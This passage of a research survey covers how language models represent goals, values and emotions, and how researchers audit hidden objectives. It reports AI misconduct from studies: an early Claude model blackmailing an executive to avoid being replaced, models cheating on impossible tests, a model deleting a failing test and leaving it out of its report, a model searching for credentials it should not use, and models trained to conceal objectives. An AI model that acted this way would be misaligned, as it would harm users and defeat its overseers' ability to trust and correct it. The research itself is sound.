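A language model can play many characters, and a prompt that describes one usually changes the model's preferences. Gilg and colleagues call the default character the Assistant. They wrote prompts for six others, including a slacker who avoids effort, a mathematician with no patience for creative writing, and an evil character who enjoys causing harm. They had derived the preference vector only from the Assistant's choices, so it might have measured what the Assistant likes even when the model was playing another character.

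Gemma processed responses that carried out harmful requests and responses that carried out similar but benign requests. The table gives the average score for the harmful responses minus the average for the benign ones.

| | Assistant | Evil character |
|---|---|---|
| Preference vector | −4.52 | +1.15 |
| Probe on a text-encoding network | −3.23 | −1.01 |

When the model played a character who liked harmful responses, the preference vector scored them above benign ones. The text-encoding network received the same conversation, including the character's description, but its scores didn't reverse. The preference vector's reversal appeared only in Gemma and only at the end of the response. At the end of the request, and in Qwen, the gap between harmful and benign scores narrowed but didn't reverse.

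Smaller changes to the character had more precise effects. Gilg and colleagues gave the models a ten-sentence biography and changed one sentence, for instance from finding talks on AI fascinating to finding them dull. Out of 50 tasks, the one that matched the edited sentence had the largest change in score in 36 of 40 comparisons for Gemma and 26 of 28 for Qwen.

Steering with the Assistant's vector also worked on every character. On average, it moved the probability of choosing a task from about 0.05 to about 0.95, and the change ranged from 0.81 to 0.96 across the six characters. It could even make the evil character choose a helpful task. If the vector had simply strengthened obedience to the character's description, it would have pushed that character towards the harmful task wherever the researchers applied it.

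When Gemma wrote freely, positive steering exaggerated whichever character Gemma was playing. Ratings of how evil the answers were rose from 3.14 to 4.9 for the evil character but stayed at the bottom of the scale for the Assistant. Stronger steering, however, raised the Assistant's compliance with harmful requests from 0 to 65 per cent, and in some cases the Assistant refused ordinary work as beneath it.

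These results suggest that the vector encodes how good something is by the standards of the current character, rather than a fixed goal. Changing the character's description changes what counts as good. In terms of the value robot, steering on a task changes one entry in the table, while a new character replaces the table. The experiments show that later steps use these entries. Whatever fills in the entries would be closer to a goal, but the experiments don't identify it.

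Berg and Kaiser found that a value can attach to an option without belonging to anyone in particular. They made a vector from passages describing positive states, such as contentment and relief, and negative ones, such as dread. A model wrote about its experience in two meaningless "zones", visiting each six times, and then chose which to continue in. To rule out any influence from the wording, the researchers had the model write everything without steering. They then had it process the finished text again, with the vector switched on only for passages about one zone and off for the final question.

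The words were the same in every condition, so only the stored activations differed. More positive steering still made five of the seven models more likely to choose the steered zone. Random directions had much smaller effects, centred near zero. Qwen3-32B and Gemma-3-27B showed no robust effect, although Gilg and colleagues controlled Gemma's choices well.

The effect was about as large when the passages described someone else's visit. Steering also changed the models' predictions of which zone a third person would choose, even if that person had never been to either. Berg and Kaiser conclude that the models represent the value as a property of the zone that applies to anyone choosing, rather than as a record of how the model itself fared there.

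The link between this value and choice seems to form during training. In successive versions of one model, OLMo-2-32B, the effect was nearly absent after initial training on text and still small after the model had learned to imitate example responses. It emerged mainly in the next stage, training on pairs of better and worse responses.

When a character comes from training instead of a prompt, a probe trained on the Assistant may not predict the character's preferences. Gilg and colleagues trained a version of Qwen-3.5-122B to be a sadist, and it chose the harmful task 78 per cent of the time. The Assistant's probe could not predict the sadist's preferences (a correlation of −0.10), and a probe trained on the sadist could not predict the Assistant's (0.05). Training may have given the sadist a partly separate representation of value. But probes did transfer between the Assistant and 11 trained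 characters in a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B, so transfer may depend on the model, the character or the kind of training.

Gilg and colleagues found no clear support for the view that a single underlying agent, with preferences of its own, plays all of a language model's characters. If one did, a probe trained on one character might pick up the agent's preferences whichever character it was applied to. When their probes made errors, the errors tended towards the preferences of the character used for training, and not especially towards the Assistant's. This is evidence against the Assistant being the underlying agent, though the test could have missed an agent whose preferences were unlike those of any of the seven characters.

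### Does predicting success amount to wanting it?

A model working on a mathematics problem might represent how likely it is to get the answer right. If a correct answer receives a reward of 1 and a wrong answer receives 0, this probability is the value of the partly written solution, meaning its expected reward.

Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, looked for this value in several small and medium-sized models. They trained a probe so that its estimate at each token matched its estimate at the next, and its last estimate matched whether the answer was correct. They then discarded the activations that the probe relied on least, and found that it still worked with fewer than 1 per cent remaining. They call the remaining ones value neurons.

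The values are only moderately accurate before the model starts its answer. Across four models and two sets of questions, the probe ranked a problem the model would solve above one it would fail 67 per cent of the time, where chance is 50. Ranking by question length alone was right 62 per cent of the time, and for the smallest model it beat the value neurons on both sets of questions. In a separate test at the end of a response, the probe's score was mostly above 80 per cent.

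Xu and colleagues also looked for neurons that track surprise, meaning a change in the chance of success. They stopped a solution after each paragraph and had the model finish it many times to see how often it succeeded. If the success rate rose from 0.3 before a paragraph to 0.8 after it, that paragraph had a surprise of +0.5. They then trained a second probe to predict these changes, again from a small share of the activations. They call the neurons it relies on dopamine neurons, because dopamine neurons in animals respond to rewards that are better or worse than expected. In one example, a single neuron peaked when the model found the key step of a proof and dipped when it made a mistake.

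Even among paragraphs that changed the success rate by more than 0.3, the only ones considered, the rank correlation between the dopamine probe's predictions of surprise and measured surprise averaged 0.28 across the layers of one model. Still, when a model wrote four versions of each paragraph and the researchers kept the one with the highest predicted surprise, the model solved 72.3 per cent of problems, compared with 66.1 per cent when they kept one at random. The best alternative method reached 67.3 per cent.

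One experiment tested whether a 7-billion-parameter model needs its value neurons by setting 1 per cent of the activations in a single layer to zero while the model solved mathematics problems. The table gives the average over four early layers.

| Activations set to zero | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| None | 75.2% |
| Value neurons | 20.3% |
| Random | 74.6% |
| Those most useful for predicting the next token | 76.4% |
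| Those with the largest weights | 71.6% |
| Those a standard pruning method ranks as most important | 65.8% |

Removing the value neurons from one of the layers left the model solving 1.2 per cent of problems. Removing them from another layer cut its scores on three sets of reasoning questions by 16 to 40 percentage points, but changed its scores on two tests of factual recall by less than 4 points. Xu and colleagues take this as preliminary evidence that the neurons are specifically related to reward. They warn that the probe may have selected some neurons because their activations are unusually large, and that it might select others if trained on different solutions.

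The length of the answers could also explain the difference. A worked solution runs to hundreds of tokens, so small errors can accumulate, while recalling a fact takes only a few tokens. Removing the value neurons while the model writes a long text that needs little reasoning would help distinguish the two explanations.

Even if the neurons track the chance of success, they might not cause the model to aim for it. A chess commentator can estimate each side's chances without caring who wins. The CoinRun agent's critic also estimated value, but it played no part in choosing actions after training. In the experiment with four versions of each paragraph, the researchers' procedure, not the model, chose the most promising one. The removal experiment doesn't settle whether the neurons drive the model's choices, because the model would get the answers wrong whether it had stopped valuing correct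 answers or could no longer do mathematics.

Asking a model to give a wrong answer on purpose would be a more informative test of what its value neurons represent. If the neurons still tracked correctness, they would be predicting whether the answer was right, whereas tracking the model's success at giving a wrong answer would mean they were following its current goal. To test whether the neurons guide choices, researchers could raise their activity while the model considers one of two equally good methods and see whether it then prefers that method.

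Success and value may be more closely connected than this suggests. *Reinforcement Learning in Language Models Recruits a Shared Functional Welfare Axis* (2026) describes language models trained in a maze designed to have no emotional associations. The vector for punished routes resembled vectors for negative emotions, and it made words about failure and impossibility more likely. Steering the models with it made them describe themselves negatively. The study concludes that reinforcement learning draws on an estimate, already present in the model, of how well things are going relative to its goals. Such an estimate would depend on the goal without specifying what the goal was.

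### Desperate, calm and angry

Emotions could influence choices without being a measure of value. In Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (April 2026), researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write short stories about characters experiencing each of 171 emotions, recorded its activations as it processed the stories, and made a vector for each emotion. The vectors respond to more than emotional words. When a user reported taking a painkiller, the "afraid" vector became more active as the stated dose rose to dangerous levels, though the rest of the message was the same.

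The model also chose between pairs of activities drawn from a set of 64, which ranged from being trusted with something important to helping defraud elderly people. It tended to prefer activities that activated vectors for positive emotions. Steering with one of these vectors while the model read about an activity made it more likely to choose that activity. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) reports that steering with emotion vectors changed behaviour in models of every size it covers, from 124 million to 3 billion parameters.

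In the first of two experiments on misconduct, an early, unreleased version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 played an email assistant at a fictional company. It learned from emails that another AI system was about to replace it, and that the executive responsible was having an affair. Across a set of similar scenarios, it resorted to blackmail 22 per cent of the time. Steering with the "desperate" vector raised this rate, and steering with the "calm" vector lowered it. The released model rarely blackmails anyone in these tests.

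In the second, the model was given programming tasks with impossible requirements, such as adding up a list of numbers faster than any honest method could. It could pass the tests only with a shortcut that would fail on other inputs. In one example, the "desperate" vector became more active after each failed attempt, peaked as the model considered cheating, and subsided once the shortcut passed the tests. Across similar tasks, adding the "desperate" vector increased cheating and adding the "calm" vector reduced it.

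Activation of the "desperate" vector fell after the shortcut worked, even though the model had passed the tests without solving the problem it had been given. This suggests that, at least in that example, the vector tracked progress towards passing the tests rather than towards a correct program.

Emotion vectors seem to represent more than a scale from bad to good, because other negative emotions did not all have the same effects as desperation. Moderate steering with "angry" increased blackmail, but at high strength the model revealed the affair to the whole company and so lost its only leverage. Weakening the vector for "nervous", another negative emotion, also increased blackmail. The vectors seem to push the model towards what a person with that emotion might do, whether or not it serves the model's apparent aim of avoiding replacement. They may change how an agent pursues a goal, or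 how much harm it will accept in doing so, more than which goal it has.

An active emotion vector may represent another character's emotion rather than the model's own. The "desperate" vector was active while the model read the executive's pleas to keep the affair quiet, and again while it planned its reply. Anthropic describes the vectors as mostly local, meaning that they represent the emotion most relevant to the current text rather than continuously tracking the assistant's state. The model learned them mostly from human writing, and later training changed when they become active.

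Someone who read only the model's reasoning could miss the influence of these representations. Weakening "calm" produced cheating with outbursts in capital letters. Strengthening "desperate" increased cheating just as much, but in some cases the reasoning looked composed and methodical.

### Combining value with belief

An agent that acts on its values also needs beliefs about what each action will lead to. In the standard account, it weights the utility of each possible outcome by its probability:

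value of action *a* = Σ *P*(outcome | *a*) × *U*(outcome)

Mazeika and colleagues tested whether models' preferences follow this rule. They asked models about lotteries, such as a 50 per cent chance of $100 and otherwise nothing, and compared the utility of each lottery with the average utility of its prizes, weighted by their probabilities. The two were closer in larger models. The same was true when models had to supply the probabilities themselves. For example, the utility of a Democrat winning the 2028 US presidential election was close to the weighted average for the possible Democratic candidates.

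The researchers also asked models about situations that could lead to a good or a bad ending with different probabilities. The larger the model, the more closely its preferences between the situations matched how good their likely endings were. The match disappeared when the researchers replaced realistic probabilities with unrealistic ones, which suggests that the models valued the situations partly for their likely consequences.

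This evidence is behavioural, so it doesn't show whether a model calculates the weighted average inside the network or has learned from text how much people like various gambles. The steering experiments do intervene inside the network, but they change the value of an option that the prompt describes. They don't show that the model works out an action's value from the outcomes it expects.

An experiment could test whether the value a model assigns to an outcome affects the value it assigns to actions that lead to that outcome. Suppose action A has a 90 per cent chance of leading to an outcome and action B has a 10 per cent chance. Researchers could steer the model only on the words that describe the outcome, enough to raise the outcome's value by 10 points, and then measure the value the model assigns to each action.

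| | Rise in value if the model weighs outcomes by probability | Rise in value if any mention of the outcome is attractive |
|---|---|---|
| Action A (90%) | 9 points | 10 points |
| Action B (10%) | 1 point | 10 points |

Changing the model's encoded probabilities should then change the values of the actions but not the value of the outcome. If both edits worked as predicted, the model would have separate representations of belief and value that it combines when choosing an action.

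None of these studies tests that link, and in almost all of the choices they examine, the model picks from options that someone else wrote. An agent fixing a bug has to think of its own options, predict where they lead and choose again after every step. A value assigned to the finished repair could affect the agent's next command only through those predictions.

<!-- Note for the editor: S6 (the full emotion-concepts paper) is not used. The researcher's note marks it "check before use" because a tool refused the paper as not to be used. The passage on emotions relies on Anthropic's own summary (S7), so the paper's correlation and Elo figures are missing; they can be added if the paper is cleared for use. -->

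## Can a goal acquired in training be found inside a language model?

Unlike the grid agent's goal, which was in its prompt, a goal acquired in training is not written anywhere people can read. The model may never mention the goal, or may deny having it when asked. To test a method for finding such goals, researchers need a model whose goal they already know, so in most experiments they start by training a chosen goal into a model.

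The best-known example is Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), by Samuel Marks and colleagues. It concerns reward models, which are networks that imitate human judges by scoring a chatbot's answers during training. A chatbot that learned which errors a reward model makes could exploit them to get higher scores.

Marks and colleagues made up 52 such errors, which they call biases. One was that reward models give high scores to recipes containing chocolate, even recipes for omelettes. They then trained Claude 3.5 Haiku in three ways:

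- on generated documents that present the 52 biases as facts
- to exploit 47 of the biases in its answers
- not to admit why it behaved like this

The model also began to exploit the other five biases and new ones that the researchers described in the prompt. The only thing these behaviours have in common is that reward models supposedly rate them highly, so the researchers conclude that the model had acquired the objective of getting high ratings from reward models. The model combined this objective with new information, as the target robot does when its charger moves.

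Four teams who did not know about this training then investigated the model. They received an example of its odd behaviour and had to explain the cause and list other behaviours with the same cause. Three teams gave the correct explanation and identified the biases. They succeeded after finding the small set of training documents about the biases, since they could then read the list of biases or ask the model for it. The fourth team, which had no access to the training data, failed. Anthropic advises against drawing strong conclusions from one experiment with four teams, and notes that a real model's problems may not trace back to a few revealing documents.

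### Sparse autoencoders

In the best-performing team, a single researcher found the documents in 90 minutes with a sparse autoencoder (SAE). This tool splits a network's activations into parts that people can interpret more easily. Individual activations are hard to interpret because each tends to respond to several unrelated things. An SAE approximates all the activations *h* in a layer as a weighted sum of learned directions:

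*ĥ* = *b* + *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + … + *f*ₙ*d*ₙ

Each direction *d* is a feature, the weight *f* is how active it is on the current input, and *b* is a constant. An SAE usually has many more features than the layer has activations, but only a few are active at a time. In the standard version, training minimises

‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² + λ(*f*₁ + *f*₂ + … + *f*ₙ)

where no *f* can be negative. The first term penalises inaccuracy, and the second penalises the use of many features at once. Researchers then label a feature by reading the texts on which it is most active, so the label is their interpretation.

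The researcher prompted the model with a sentence about an AI with potentially concerning behaviours, and searched through the active features until one concerned reward model biases. Marks and colleagues found the documents about these biases just as easily without looking inside the model, by searching the training data for texts similar in meaning to the same prompt. The feature search was therefore not needed to uncover what the model would not say.

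The SAE was more useful when the investigation started from an odd behaviour, such as the model adding chocolate to an omelette recipe. Searching for similar texts only finds more recipes, but SAE features for reward model biases were active while the model wrote the recipe. Switching these features on and off showed that they helped cause the model to add the chocolate.

### Where the objective's features are active

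Lindsey and colleagues studied the same model with the method they had used on Haiku's rhymes. They found a feature that, in ordinary text, is active almost only in passages about the biases or the fictional study that reports them. They gave the model 100 short questions and statements, formatted as a conversation between a human and an assistant, and the feature was active in all of them. Without that format, it was active in only one, a request for a poem, which relates to one of the biases.

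Suppressing this feature and several related ones made the biased behaviour much less common. The table shows the results for two prompts, one asking for a poem and the other for a list of law schools.

| Behaviour | Did the model practise it in training? | Normal rate | Rate with features suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds a verse about the poem it has just written | No | 48% | 12% |
| Tells the user to report crimes to the emergency services | No | 42% | 6% |
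| Tells the user to vote | Yes | 56% | 0% |

The chocolate bias worked differently. When asked for the best ingredient to put in a soup, the model answered "Chocolate". The bias features contributed only weakly to this answer. Features for herbs and other ordinary cooking topics promoted "chocolate" more strongly, without involving the bias features. Training seems to have given the model a direct association between cooking and chocolate, alongside the general mechanism. Suppressing the bias features still changed the answer to "vegetables", so this association was not enough by itself to produce the original answer.

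A good test of this account would be to tell the model that reward models now penalize chocolate. If it aims for high scores, it should leave chocolate out, but it might still add chocolate by reflex.

### Knowing about a goal and having it

A feature for an objective may be active because the model has information about that objective, not because the model pursues it. Suppose a robot is heading for cell 8 and also stores a note that another robot always goes to cell 3. A probe could read the number 3 from the first robot's memory, but erasing the note would not change where the first robot goes.

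Unlike that note, the bias features are active in conversations that have nothing to do with reward models, and the model's behaviour depends on them. But suppressing them might remove the knowledge the model needs to pursue its objective but leave the objective in place. A model that aimed for high scores would also stop adding verses to its poems if it could not recall what reward models rate highly.

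The closest thing to a goal in this analysis may be the connection through which features for the assistant's role activate the bias features. It activates them in every conversation, whether or not the user has mentioned the biases. If researchers could cut this connection and leave the bias features otherwise intact, the model might still describe the biases but no longer exploit them. That result would be good evidence that the cut had removed the goal and kept the knowledge.

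### Asking the model

Asking a model about its objectives is simpler than analysing its activations, but the model may lie. In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) tried to make models' answers more honest. They gave GPT-4.1 long tasks with a hidden objective in the system prompt, such as booking only American Airlines flights even though they cost far more. They also instructed the model in the prompt to keep the objective secret, and it always denied having one.

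They then trained a copy of the model on 770 short exchanges in which the model answers a factual question, sometimes wrongly, and then says honestly whether its answer was true. The training data never mentioned hidden objectives, yet the copy nearly always admitted to having one. On a scale where 1 means no missed objectives and no false alarms, its answers scored 0.98, compared with 0 for the original model. It also revealed 28 to 100 per cent of an objective's details, depending on the task.

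This method mainly reveals what the prompt told the model to do. The copy reported its hidden objective whether or not it had achieved that objective. When Li and colleagues questioned it about tasks that the original GPT-4.1 had carried out, it detected hidden objectives almost as well as it did for its own tasks, although it recovered fewer details. The copy can do this by reading the prompt, without any insight into its own motives. Li and colleagues caution that the results may not apply to objectives acquired in training, which a model might pursue without being able to describe them.

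Even when an objective does come from training, whether a model admits to it is also only loosely related to whether the model pursues it. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, recreated the reward-pleasing model using Llama 3.3 70B. (A model organism is a model that researchers deliberately give a flaw to study it.) An automated interviewer could get the model to talk about the biases when it had trained only on the documents, before any training that favoured exploiting them. Later training against such admissions reduced them to almost zero, but the model exploited the biases as much as before.

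An SAE revealed a possible clue that the interviewer could no longer get from this model. One of the SAE's features was active both where the model exploited a bias and on documents describing the biases, although the SAE had been trained on the original Llama, not on this model or its documents. But in the original Llama, this feature responds mostly to technical subjects such as chemistry, so an auditor might not have recognised it as a clue. The researchers are unsure whether it would have helped a team that did not already know the answer.

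Even a model that is not concealing anything may describe its preferences inaccurately. Eleos AI Research, which studies AI welfare, tested Claude Mythos Preview for Anthropic's April 2026 system card, a report on the model's abilities and risks. The model was largely consistent about which tasks it said it preferred, but among harmless tasks these statements only weakly predicted its choices. For example, it said it liked complex tasks but did not choose them over simple ones.

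### Does looking inside improve an audit?

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) compared auditing tools on 56 models. Most of the comparison used versions of Llama 3.3 70B with planted behaviours. The 14 behaviours include a secret preference for Russia's geopolitical interests and a habit of cheating on impossible programming tests. Each behaviour appears in four versions of the model, which differ in how the researchers planted it and how they trained the model not to disclose it.

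An AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. When it could use only ordinary conversation, its guesses included a correct one 35.5 per cent of the time. The best tool raised this to 58.0 per cent. The tool had another language model write many varied texts for the model under investigation to continue, and it did not use that model's activations.

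Tools that read or edit activations helped less. They raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on models that had learned their behaviour from documents and had the weaker training against disclosure, but made little difference on models that had learned it from example conversations. On models with stronger training against disclosure, the investigator did nearly 4 percentage points worse with these tools than without them.

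The investigator often failed to use the evidence it had. For a model that cheats on programming tests, an SAE found features for the format of competitive programming problems, but the investigator asked only general questions about puzzles and coding. In another case, it asked about AI regulation after seeing features for that subject, and found the hidden bias in 8 of 16 attempts instead of 1. The best tools that did not use activations succeeded in 15 of 16. The investigator, Haiku 4.5, is a small model from 2025, and more capable models may make better use of internal evidence.

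These models may also be easier to audit than models whose goals arise unplanned. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues note that training on a narrow topic changes a small, interpretable part of a model's representations. Training on documents makes auditing easier still, because the documents describe the behaviour in words. The reward-pleasing model also learned about its biases from documents, so it is not surprising that some of its features correspond to them. A model that learned to please its graders through trial and error might have no feature that corresponds so closely to its objective. Several of the behaviours in *AuditBench*, such as flattery, may not involve a goal at all.

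### Describing activations in words

Instead of interpreting features one at a time, researchers can train a language model to describe activations directly. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, do this with two models. A verbaliser turns an activation *h* into a written description *z*, and a reconstructor tries to recover the activation from the description. The verbaliser's reward is higher when the reconstruction is closer:

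reward = −‖*h* − *ĥ*(*z*)‖²

This stage of training doesn't require anyone to supply correct descriptions. In an automated audit of a deliberately misaligned model, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that agents with this tool outperformed the alternatives. These agents could succeed even without the model's training data, which the unsuccessful human team had also lacked.

The descriptions contain many errors. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested four of the released verbalisers by splitting their descriptions into claims and comparing these with the text the target model had read. Between 76 and 93 per cent of the claims contradicted the text or had no support in it. For one text that gave a performer's real name, the description correctly mentioned that a real name was given but invented several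 wrong ones.

The descriptions are still informative. Given only a description, another language model could pick the text's true continuation out of ten options at least 96 per cent of the time. When Lek and colleagues trained their own verbalisers, the descriptions became more informative but less reliable as training went on. They propose a modified training method that slows the growth in unsupported claims.

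These error rates do not directly measure how reliably the tool finds hidden goals. The test compares each claim with the text, so a correct claim about a goal that the text never mentions would also count as an error.

Šekrst and Geld (2026) object to the training method itself in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*. They argue that a description can identify an activation while wrongly explaining what it does. For example, a verbaliser might always write "wants to help" for one activation and "wants to deceive" for another. The reconstructor could recover both activations just as well if the two phrases were swapped.

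Munigety describes earlier findings that broad themes are correct more often than specific details, and that claims repeated across neighbouring tokens are more reliable than those that appear once. Comparing two models may also help. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes how a model's activations changed when researchers trained it to conceal a secret word. Its method recovered the word from most of the test models. But a model can hold a secret word without pursuing any goal, and the method was worse than the best alternatives at detecting broader misalignment.

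### Claude Mythos Preview

For the Claude Mythos Preview system card, Anthropic used SAEs, a verbaliser and emotion vectors to examine early versions of the model that sometimes broke rules or took risks to complete a task. Nobody had planted a hidden goal in the model. Anthropic searched training records for unusually strong activation of features for concepts such as deception, then discarded groups of records in which the model was only reading about the concept or writing fiction that involved it. This removes the simplest cases in which a feature reflects what the model knows about rather than what it is pursuing.

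In one session, the model lacked the credentials it needed to finish a coding task and searched for them in places it should have left alone. A feature for unsafe and risky code was active during the search. Strengthening this feature led the model to recognise the danger and refuse. Weakening it also reduced the search, because the model did the task by ordinary means. If the feature represented a desire to do unsafe things, strengthening it should have made the model search more.

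Anthropic suggests that the feature represents both the unsafe action and a negative judgement of it. The model may therefore have been pursuing only the task its user had set. Features for persisting after a failure and for trying another approach were also active. Anthropic speculates that the drive to complete the task outweighed the risks the model had recognised.

Another episode is more like the planted case. The model had to make five failing tests pass without modifying any test files. Its solution broke a sixth test, so it deleted that test and did not mention this in its report. The model never wrote about being graded, but the verbaliser's descriptions mentioned a grader on about a tenth of the tokens. One description read "grading will check this".

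This does not show that the model's goal was to please the grader. The prompt said that most of the model's reward would come from fixing the failing tests, so any model that could interpret the prompt would have information about the reward. Anthropic found no SAE feature for awareness of a grader, but suspects that the SAE was too small to have learned one. Unlike Lindsey and colleagues, Anthropic did not test whether the representation affected the model's behaviour.

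It did run such a test on representations of being evaluated. In simulated conversations designed to reveal misbehaviour, the model showed signs of recognising a test in 7.6 per cent of its turns, usually without writing about it. In real coding sessions within the company, the figure was about 0.3 per cent. Suppressing the related vectors in an early version of the model made it moderately more willing to help with misuse, perhaps by changing its beliefs about its situation rather than its goals.

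### Emotions or situations?

Two of the system card's findings about emotion vectors seem to conflict. To study destructive actions, such as deleting files without permission, Anthropic cut off transcripts of real sessions just before the action and had the model continue from there. Vectors for "peaceful" and "relaxed" made destructive actions more likely, while vectors for frustration and paranoia made them less likely. But in the section on the model's welfare, vectors for desperation and frustration became more active as the model repeatedly failed at a task, in some cases just before it cheated.

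Peiris (2026), in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*, proposes two readings of these results. The first is that the model may have representations that work like emotions and drive its behaviour, so that relaxation would lead it to act without stopping to think and desperation would lead it to extreme measures. The second is that the model may represent its situation, such as how many options it has left and whether anyone is watching, and do what usually follows in such situations. On this reading, emotion vectors capture only part of that representation, because people often describe situations in emotional terms.

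Peiris favours the second reading. When the model tried to prove an inequality that cannot be proved, the "desperate" vector rose as its attempts failed and fell when the model settled for a trivial case. The "satisfied" vector then rose as the model presented a wrong final proof. Peiris argues that the model had nothing to be satisfied about, but had moved on to presenting finished work. But people can also be satisfied with a wrong proof if they believe it is right.

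The findings may not conflict, because they concern different behaviours. Anthropic found that negative emotion vectors reduced destructive actions by making the model deliberate more. Deliberation might prevent a careless deletion but do little to stop a model from cheating after it has tried everything else. The evidence for Mythos Preview's desperation is also only a correlation, and the experiments in which steering with the "desperate" vector increased cheating used Claude Sonnet 4.5.

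Peiris proposes deciding between the readings by applying emotion vectors to two episodes in which the model concealed what it had done. The system card reports only SAE features and verbal descriptions for these episodes. If the activity of the emotion vectors did not change while features for concealment were active, monitoring emotions would miss some of the most worrying behaviour. This result would not rule out the first reading completely, because emotions might still drive other behaviour.

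Neither reading identifies the model's goal. Anthropic looked for the source of the misbehaviour by comparing the final model with an earlier version that had only learned to predict text. Cheating and overeagerness were more common in the final model, while destructive actions and concealment were slightly less common. Anthropic could not trace these changes to particular representations, partly because the effects of individual features changed during training, but in some cases it found training examples that had directly reinforced very similar behaviour. This suggests that at least some of the misbehaviour consists of specific habits, like the other model's habit of adding chocolate. An undetected objective could have produced the rest, and Anthropic has no list of planted biases to check against.

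## Is there a fact about which goal an agent has?

Researchers can check claims about a goal they planted in an agent against what they planted, but for a goal that arises unplanned, we need some other account of what would make a claim correct. Interpretationists hold that an agent has whichever goals best make sense of its behaviour. Representationalists also require something inside the agent that stands for the goal and helps to produce its actions. Sceptics doubt that there is an objective property to measure.

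### Goals as the best explanation of behaviour

Interpretationism grew out of a problem that the philosophers Donald Davidson and David Lewis called radical interpretation. In Lewis's version, which Chalmers (2025) quotes in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, the task is to work out what a man named Karl believes, wants and means from all the physical facts about him. Davidson lets the interpreter use only Karl's behaviour, while Lewis also allows facts about what goes on inside him.

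According to *AI Wellbeing* (2025), Davidson and Dennett hold that having beliefs and desires consists in behaving in ways that make sense as rational given those beliefs and desires. The paper discusses a simulated character, run by a language model, whose initial description included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. The character had a long series of conversations during the day. Unless we attribute that goal to the character, little connects those conversations or explains why the party gradually took shape.

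*Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2024) applies interpretationism to language models. On this view, a model can have an attitude without a matching internal state, as long as its behaviour shows the right patterns. Failing to find a goal in a network's activations would therefore not show that the agent lacks one.

If a system has a goal whenever its behaviour fits that goal, goals may be too easy to have. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) points out that a broken thermostat that always sets a room to 20 degrees fits the goal of keeping it at 20 degrees. A rock fits the goal of rolling downhill, or of convincing everyone that it is a rock. Beliefs are about as easy to attribute. *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) proves that an observer can interpret any agent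 that succeeds at a regulation task as having beliefs about its environment and updating them, although the beliefs may be trivial.

Dennett argues that we should attribute goals only where doing so is useful. Abel and colleagues reply that the observer has to choose the standard of usefulness, as well as where the agent ends and its environment begins, and which changes in its behaviour count as adapting. They call these choices a reference frame and conclude that whether a system is an agent depends on the frame.

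Which goal a language-model agent has depends on where we draw the agent's boundary. If the agent includes its prompt, GPT-OSS-20B in the grid world has the goal of reaching the square marked G. If the agent is only the trained network, that goal is part of its surroundings, and the network has at most a disposition to follow instructions.

The question of which goal an agent has can still have an answer when that answer depends on the observer's frame. A passenger's speed, for example, depends on whether we measure it against the train or the ground, and both measurements can be correct. An observer sets the frame by fixing the boundary, the outcome and the range of circumstances. It is then an ordinary question whether the agent brings about that outcome across those circumstances. Abel and colleagues leave open how to choose a frame, and suggest comparing frames by how well they predict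 or explain.

### Goals as internal states

In *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, Friedman and Duede (2026) describe representationalists as looking for internal states that carry information, can affect what the system does, and have content that the world can match or fail to match. To count as a belief, desire or intention, such a state must also play the role typical of its kind. A desire, for example, disposes the system to act in ways that would bring about the desire's content if the system's beliefs were true.

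In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein compare language models with several philosophical theories of representation and argue that the models have internal representations. Friedman and Duede say that Goldstein and Levinstein find it less clear that models use their representations of truth to guide what they do.

Chalmers proposes a research programme called propositional interpretability, which aims to find a system's attitudes to propositions (claims that can be true or false). Finding concepts isn't enough, because features for "kill" and "humans" could both be active whether a model represents "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Researchers also need to identify the model's attitude to the whole proposition, because a model that represents the outbreak of a war might believe that the war has begun or have the goal of bringing it about.

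The long-term aim is a "thought log" that records a system's attitudes as they change. For a chess program, the log might list the goal of winning, a judgement that a certain queen move has an 80 per cent chance of winning, and then the goal of making that move.

Chalmers gives two reasons why researchers have made more progress on beliefs than on goals. First, probes learn from labelled examples. Researchers can label an example by whether a key is in a chest, but they have no independent record of an agent's goals to use as labels. Second, probes don't measure what a state causes, which is central to what a goal is.

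Propositional interpretability suits representationalism but does not depend on it. Chalmers allows that a network could have propositional attitudes even if its design contains no separate parts for them. A thought log for the value robot in the corridor could therefore list "be in cell 8" as a goal, even though the robot stores no target.

Friedman and Duede object that researchers cannot distinguish similar attitudes by looking inside a model unless they also observe the model in many contexts. For example, a lawyer may proceed as if a client is innocent without believing it. Both belief and this kind of acceptance guide action, but acceptance varies with what is at stake, while belief should follow the evidence. A probe trained on true and false sentences would not distinguish belief from acceptance.

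The philosopher Williams studied features like those behind Haiku's rhymes and argued that they lack the commitment of a human intention, because a rhyming word the model does not choose can still influence the line. Friedman and Duede answer that people also keep a plan B in mind and let it shape how they carry out plan A. To see which comparison fits, researchers could block the chosen word partway through the line and check whether the model switches smoothly to the alternative. That experiment needs both an internal edit and a change of circumstances, so Williams's objection is a reason to combine evidence from both.

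### Many mechanisms for one goal

Rajcic and Søgaard argue that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively. In their view, a measurement shows how well a modelling framework fits a system rather than a property of the system itself. Their mouse-and-cheese cases support this for behavioural measures, and they make two further arguments about internal measures.

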